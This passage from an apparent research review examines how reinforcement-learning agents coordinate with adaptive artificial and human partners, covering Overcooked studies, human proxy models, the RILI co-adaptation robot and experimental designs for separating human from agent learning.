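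At D = 0.25, cooperation was fairly high for B up to 0.2 and fell steadily beyond that. With a higher D, it failed at lower levels of exploration. The pattern was much the same on grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents. These comparisons use separate training runs, each tested with frozen weights. They show that exploration can prevent a population from cooperating by the end of training, which is different from trained cooperators ceasing to cooperate when a partner changes during a test.

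Weng and Lee attribute the failure to the network's internal representation. As B rose, the average gap between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, so the network no longer distinguished clearly between the two actions. The values themselves stayed within normal bounds, so training had not become numerically unstable. An agent with no gap would cooperate half the time at the test temperature, which makes the failure closer to indifference than to a firm preference for defection. Weng and Lee counted the shared network as collapsed when cooperation fell below 55 per cent, so an indifferent agent would meet their criterion.

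The network's hidden-layer activations formed clearer clusters at moderate exploration and more diffuse ones at high exploration. But cooperation fell throughout, and the clustering method did not use the agents' actions, so the clusters are weak evidence about why cooperation fell.

In one of two more direct tests of the explanation, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. This made cooperation less sensitive to exploration. The highest D at which cooperation met the criterion partly recovered at high exploration instead of continuing to fall. However, the grouped agents cooperated so much less at low exploration that the criterion for them was 15 per cent.

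In the other intervention, the network received the current temperature and a signal of training progress as extra inputs. With both inputs, cooperation stayed stable and even rose slightly as B increased. The temperature alone helped cooperation at low and moderate exploration but hurt it at high exploration, and the progress signal alone helped only in a narrow range. Weng and Lee argue that the network needs these signals because the same neighbouring moves mean different things early and late in training.

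This is plausible, and it resembles the "fingerprint" used to stabilise learning from stored experience. But the memory of past play held 90,000 entries and received 900 per step, so it covered only the last 100 steps. Both signals hardly change over 100 of the 95,000 steps, so it is unclear why they helped so much.

Incentives may also explain more of the failure than Weng and Lee allow. They point out that cooperation fell even when the payoffs stayed the same, but exploration changes the return from cooperating. At D = 0.25, defecting earns an agent 0.25 more in the current round whatever a neighbour does, and a neighbour's cooperation in the next round adds 1.25 to the agent's payoff. With Weng and Lee's discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring later rounds, cooperating gives a higher return only if it raises the neighbour's chance of cooperating next by more than 20 percentage points.

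Suppose the neighbour reciprocates, and its estimated value for returning the agent's last move is 0.1 higher than for doing the opposite. The agent's cooperation then raises the neighbour's chance of cooperating by 46 percentage points at temperature 0.1, 24 points at 0.2 and about 17 points at 0.3. The increase at 0.3 is too small to make cooperation worthwhile. Exploration by partners can therefore make defection the better choice even for an agent with a perfect representation. Testing a different network for each agent, at the same levels of exploration, would help to separate the two explanations.

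The arrangement of neighbours mattered less than the paper's abstract suggests. In the results, a random network with four neighbours per agent behaved almost exactly like the grid, although according to the abstract, random networks eliminate cooperation. Only a "small-world" network, which adds long-range links, had low cooperation at every level of exploration.

### Partners that adapt within an episode

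A partner with frozen weights can also respond to the ego agent if its memory lets it adapt during play. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) applies the idea of a cognitive hierarchy to such partners. It first trains agents that each follow one convention, then agents that can adapt to some of the conventions but not all. The ego agent trains with both groups, so it has to find out whether its partner can move to a better convention or whether to follow the partner's.

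They tested the method in a repeated matching game, a game of meeting at a landmark, and Task-Relay, where two agents build an object with a series of tools. These are the scores when every convention had a different value:

| Game | Fixed partners, best other method | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners, best other method | Adaptive partners, ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
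| Matching | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Sriraman and colleagues report a gain of 10 to 50 per cent with adaptive partners and a loss of 0 to 5 per cent with fixed partners. The loss was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value, with their agent scoring 74.3 against 81.3 for the best other method. The loss comes from time spent testing other conventions. When a fixed partner in the matching game kept to the worst convention, most other agents adopted it within three rounds, while theirs tried alternatives for three to six of the 20 rounds.

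Adaptive partners can also cause a failure that fixed partners would not. In Task-Relay with equally valuable conventions, SyKLRBR, an earlier hierarchical method, scored 87.6 with fixed partners and 8.6 with adaptive ones. Sriraman and colleagues explain such results as a deadlock, in which each agent repeats non-committal actions while waiting for the other to commit. Both agents can follow, but neither has learned to lead. Another method, which trained with partners at several stages of skill, scored 82.7 with the adaptive partners, so the deadlock is not inevitable.

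In a social dilemma, the same responsiveness can lead selfish agents to cooperate. Weis and colleagues trained recurrent agents in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, half the time with another learning agent and half with simple partners whose chance of cooperating depended only on the last round. The agents came to cooperate with each other. When they trained only with another learner, or were told at the start which partner they had, they ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues argue that varied partners teach an agent to adapt during the episode, that another agent can then learn to exploit this adaptation, and that two agents trying to exploit each other push each other towards cooperation. With the standard A2C algorithm, pairs that started as exploiters did move towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection. The partners tested were simple fixed strategies, a frozen agent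 that adapted within the episode, and other learning agents. None was human, and no partner was replaced during an episode.

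## Human partners who adapt during play

People are a harder test than any of these learning partners because they change in several ways at once. Within a few minutes of playing with a trained agent, a person learns the controls, forms an opinion of the agent, tries out different roles and makes mistakes, and some people go through this much faster than others. *Beyond Single Stationary Policies* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes human behaviour in joint tasks as non-stationary, with varying levels of initiative and different strategies. Many of the experimental controls used with artificial partners are unavailable with people, because an experimenter can freeze, copy or reset a network but not a person.

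### Self-play agents meet people

Carroll and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of their five Overcooked layouts, then used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a player's next action from the current state. For each layout they made two models of human play from separate halves of the recordings. They used one as a training partner for an agent and the other, the "human proxy", in place of people in simulated tests.

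Agents trained by self-play or population-based training did very well with partners trained the same way and drastically worse with the proxy. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the proxy was a weaker cook, but the agents also fell far short of a best-response agent trained with the proxy itself. The agent trained with the first human model came much closer to that agent's performance.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five layouts with only one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the other two in three layouts and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage over the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01) was statistically significant, but the pattern was weaker than in simulation.

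Carroll and colleagues speculate that the gap shrank in the user study because people adapted to the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup to the serving area by the same route, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, the agents often kept to one direction of travel and collided with people until the people gave way. The agents' networks used only the current state, so they could not learn about a particular person during a game. Only the people could learn, which probably helped the least flexible agents most. The agents in the user study also had slightly different training settings from those in the final simulations, which may account for some of the difference.

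They left out 41 games, including some in which the participant did nothing and many in which the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They think these people, who knew their partner was an AI, were testing its limits. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Leaving out such games makes sense if the aim is to measure how well an agent helps people who want to cooperate. But a frustrating agent might make people stop trying, and leaving those games out would hide its worst results. There is little sign of that here, since the excluded games included 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with each of the others.

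Carroll and colleagues modelled the human as stationary, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who learn during play. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) later trained an agent without human recordings, using a population of self-play partners and saved copies from earlier in those partners' training. The agent scored significantly higher with people than agents trained by self-play, by population play or with a human model. The saved copies exposed it to less skilled partners but, unlike people, they do not improve during a game.

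### A robot that learns how its partner responds

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, designed an algorithm called RILI for partners whose way of responding can itself change. They divide play into short interactions. The partner keeps one strategy z throughout an interaction and then updates it:

zᵢ₊₁ = f(zᵢ, τᵢ)

τᵢ is the robot's record of its own states, actions and rewards in interaction i, and f is the partner's rule for responding. Suppose a person and a robot each add a coloured block to a tower. One person might choose the colour the robot chose last time, another might avoid it, and a third might go through the colours in order. Each of these rules is a different f. A person may also change from one rule to another without warning.

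The robot never observes z or f. One network compresses each interaction into ten numbers that describe the partner's strategy, a second infers the response rule from the last four strategies, and a third predicts the next strategy. The robot uses these predictions to choose its actions. Because it learns from reward over repeated interactions, it can also learn to steer the partner towards strategies that earn the robot more reward.

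In the main simulation of changing rules, the robot tried to reach a partner hiding somewhere on a circle. After each interaction, the partner's rule had a 1, 5, 10 or 20 per cent chance of changing. At 1 and 5 per cent, RILI performed nearly as well as an oracle that always knew the hiding place. It did worse as changes became more frequent, but still outperformed methods that assume a single response rule.

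The length of the robot's memory helps to explain the decline. The robot infers a rule from four strategies and uses it to predict a fifth. This works well only if the same rule produced all four steps between the five strategies. The rule stays the same about 97 per cent of the time when the chance of change is 1 per cent, but only 51 per cent of the time when it is 20 per cent. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because no robot can infer a new rule before observing any of its effects, whereas the oracle is given the hiding place.

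Parekh and Losey also asked people online how they would evade the robot, and turned the answers into four new rules. The robot's performance dropped when it first encountered these rules and took 1,000 interactions to return to near the oracle's level, which is a long time for a human partner to wait.

In the first of their two user studies, 22 people played tag against a virtual robot that tried to catch them, so the study tested adaptation to an opponent, not cooperation. Each person played against RILI and against LILI, an earlier method that assumes everyone responds in the same way. The robots started with no training and played 15,000 rounds with each method, about 680 per person. RILI caught people 37 per cent more often than LILI did. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the half of the circle nearer the robot's starting point significantly more often with RILI, which suggests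 that it had learned to influence them.

The robot kept its training when a new participant sat down and received no signal that its partner had changed. Parekh and Losey report how often the robot caught people over the whole run, which does not show how long it took to adjust to each new participant.

The second study used the tower task, with 11 people and a real robot arm. Parekh and Losey first trained the robot with simulated people who copied it, avoided it or ignored it. Each participant then played 30 interactions with each method. RILI matched the person's block significantly more often than LILI, and did so for 10 of the 11 participants. LILI chose the middle block 86.7 per cent of the time, but people working with it chose that block only 33.6 per cent of the time.

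The experimenters asked participants to choose a pattern and keep to it throughout, so this comparison isolates the robot's adaptation fairly well. But that instruction also removes much of what makes people difficult partners. The one exception among the 11 had accidentally used different patterns with the two methods. *RILI* (2022), an earlier version of the work, controlled people more tightly by assigning each participant one of three ways of responding. The robot learned to influence them within 35 interactions.

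*A behavioural transformer for effective collaboration* (Mon-Williams, Stouraitis and Vijayakumar, 2023) uses simulated players to study collaboration with a "non-stationary human". A robot had to predict where a player would hit a ball. The player's choice depended on a constant preference, the previous episode and the previous action, in proportions that varied between players. A transformer that read the last 25 steps learned to play optimally even when the target changed within an episode, while methods that assume fixed behaviour within an episode did not. However, the player's next choice followed exactly from its recent history, so perfect prediction was possible. Mon-Williams and colleagues left tests with people to later work.

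### When the score changes, who adapted?

If a person and an agent score higher at the end of a session than at the start, the person may have done all the adapting. A lower score may mean that the person gave up on the agent, and the score can stay flat even when the way they play together has changed.

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) reports a study, meant mainly to demonstrate its software, in which 23 people each played 20 episodes in Cramped Room with the same self-play agent, whose policy stayed fixed. The teams' scores did not change significantly over the session, but the people gradually delivered a larger share of the dishes. Over the same number of episodes, 18 pairs of people improved steadily.

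McDonald and Gonzalez explain that the agent could do most of the work alone, so the people's learning did not show in the score. Since the agent's policy was fixed, the shift in deliveries presumably began with the people. This shift does not show that they did more work overall, because someone who takes over the deliveries may put fewer onions in the pot. In a fast volleyball game in the same paper, rallies hardly got longer over 30 points, apparently because people had too little practice to master the game.

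A falling score is just as ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person working alone in Cramped Room could earn about 220 points in 1,200 steps. Suppose a team's score falls from 400 points to 220. The person may have stopped relying on the agent and started cooking alone, even though the agent plays as before. An experimenter can check this by measuring what each player earns alone, counting how often each waits for or uses the other's work, and giving the person a different partner afterwards. If the person cooperates again with the new partner, tiredness is unlikely to explain the drop.

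Rising scores are hardest to interpret when both sides can adapt. *NestRL* trains agents for this situation in two stages. It first trains partners that adapt to several fixed cooks, each with its own recipe, and then trains the ego agent with frozen versions of those adaptive partners. In tests with new adaptive partners, six agent designs succeeded in 35 to 63 per cent of episodes after their original training, and in 68 to 92 per cent after the two-stage training. The agents trained in two stages had an advantage because they had trained with the same kind of partner used in the tests.

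The agents had learned to lead. When all partners could make every recipe, the *NestRL* agent committed to a recipe before its partner in about four out of five episodes. The partner adopted the agent's choice in 84 per cent of those episodes, so much of the visible adjustment came from the partner.

The same may be true of people. In the study with 25 participants, teams with the *NestRL* agent delivered the dish in 79.6 per cent of episodes, against 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). Success rose over consecutive episodes only with the *NestRL* agent, so general practice is an unlikely cause. *NestRL* attributes the rise to the robot adapting to its partner, but people could have learned to follow an agent that commits early, while PACE gave them less to follow. A record of who chose a recipe first, and who changed their choice, would help to distinguish these explanations.

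People's impressions also cannot establish that an agent's adaptation improved coordination. Wang and colleagues had 36 people play 32 rounds each in Coordination Ring, and half of them preferred CooT to the other agents. Participants often remarked that its coordination improved as they played. CooT does revise its play between episodes, but people could have the same impression of an agent that never changes if they were getting better at predicting it.

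### Designs that separate the two

Many studies have each person play with several agents in random order. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played six rounds each, with a different agent in every round. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, people played one game with each of three agents. Each game lasted 2,400 steps, or four minutes, partly so that the experimenters could compare how well teams adapted within a game. At that speed, the usual 400-step game would last 40 seconds.

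If each person plays with the agents in a random order, then on average no agent benefits from being played last, when people have had the most practice. Random order doesn't show who adapted, because an agent can score well by learning about people quickly or by being easy for people to learn about. People can also carry habits from one agent to the next. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one agent, but they then had to compare agents played by different people. Their participants also played the layouts in a fixed order, so differences between layouts may partly reflect practice.

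Freezing the agent and clearing its memory before each episode isolates the person's learning, because any trend across episodes must then come from the person or from chance. Asking people to keep to one pattern, as in the tower study, isolates the agent's adaptation instead. Neither design shows what happens when both adapt at once.

For that, an experimenter can train a person and an agent together and then test each with other partners. Suppose such tests gave these numbers of dishes per game:

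| | Agent before joint training | Agent after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Person new to the game | 4 | 5 |
| Person after joint training | 7 | 10 |

The score rose from 4 to 10 dishes over the joint training. The person's learning accounts for 3 of the 6 extra dishes, since a trained person makes 7 with the original agent. The agent's learning accounts for 1, since the trained agent makes 5 with a beginner. The other 2 appear only when both have trained. The experimenter needs other beginners to test with the trained agent (the top right cell), because the original participant can't unlearn the game.

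In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) ran part of this design. A robot arm held a tray with a ball on it. A person controlled the tilt along one axis and a learning agent the other, so neither could steer the ball to the goal alone. Seven people each trained for 80 trials of up to 40 seconds with their own copy of a partly trained agent. The experimenters then froze the agents. Each person played ten trials with their own agent, ten with each of four agents trained by other people, and ten more with their own, without knowing which agent was which.

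Three participants played consistently well with the agents they had trained. Three others did poorly with theirs but better with an agent called S1. S1 was not simply the better player, because the first three did much worse with it than with their own agents. The second three's low scores were therefore partly due to their agents, not just a lack of skill. People also tended to do better with agents that acted more like their own.

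Seven people are too few for firm conclusions, and the other agents had an advantage. Shafti and colleagues chose three of these agents because they had performed as well as a human partner in a pilot study, and an expert had trained the fourth for longer. The researchers also did not test the trained participants with the original agent, so the design cannot show how much of the improvement during training came from the person. *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (2019), an earlier account of the work, notes a further complication, which is that the data the agent learns from also change as the person improves.

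The agent's part is easier to measure because an experimenter can copy the agent. At the end of a session, one copy could keep its current memory and another could be given the agent's memory from near the start. If both copies face the same situations, any systematic difference in their actions is due to what the agent stored between those two points.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* made a similar comparison with artificial partners. In the same kitchen situation, its agent put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but tended to use another pot if the partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup was started. The paper also had 73 people play a 200-step game with each of six agents, and this agent earned the most.

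A classifier trained to recognise a partner's stage of training from the agent's hidden states also worked to some extent with people. The people it classed as most advanced reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, although the relationship was loose. This suggests that the agent distinguishes between people of different skill. To show that the agent also tracks one person's improvement, the experimenters would need to compare the classifier's estimates over a session with a separate measure of that person's skill.

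### Why recorded play cannot replace a person

A human proxy can show how an agent copes with human-like routes, delays and mistakes. But Carroll and colleagues' proxies cannot show which player adapted, because they do not learn during play. Each is a small feedforward network that receives only the current state. If the agent blocks a doorway 20 times, the proxy has the same action probabilities on its 21st approach as on its first. The only exception is a hand-written rule that makes the proxy act at random after being stuck in one place for three steps.

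A proxy therefore cannot learn to avoid a stubborn agent, lose patience with an unhelpful one or take over the deliveries. Testing with a proxy may overstate the harm done by agents that people can learn to work around, and miss the harm done by agents that people abandon. An agent trained with a proxy also has no chance to learn that its own behaviour can change how a person plays, as Carroll and colleagues note about their own agent.

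Adding memory to the proxy would only partly help. The recordings are of people playing with other people, so they do not show how anyone responds to an agent that always takes the same route. Carroll and colleagues also discarded games in which a pair earned less than roughly what one person could earn alone. This removed some of the confusion and failed cooperation that a realistic proxy would have to reproduce.

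Even small errors in a model of a human partner can disrupt cooperation. In one simulation, a planner used one human model to plan its actions but played with another. The two models were built from different halves of the same recordings, yet the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The planner did well when its partner was the model it had used for planning. The planner and the models always took their most likely action, which made the loops harder to escape.

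Carroll and colleagues suggest regularly recording new games between people and the current agent, then retraining the human model on them. If the model has a memory and the sessions are long enough, it could learn how people adapt to that agent. But people may respond differently to the retrained agent, so each new version would need new recordings.
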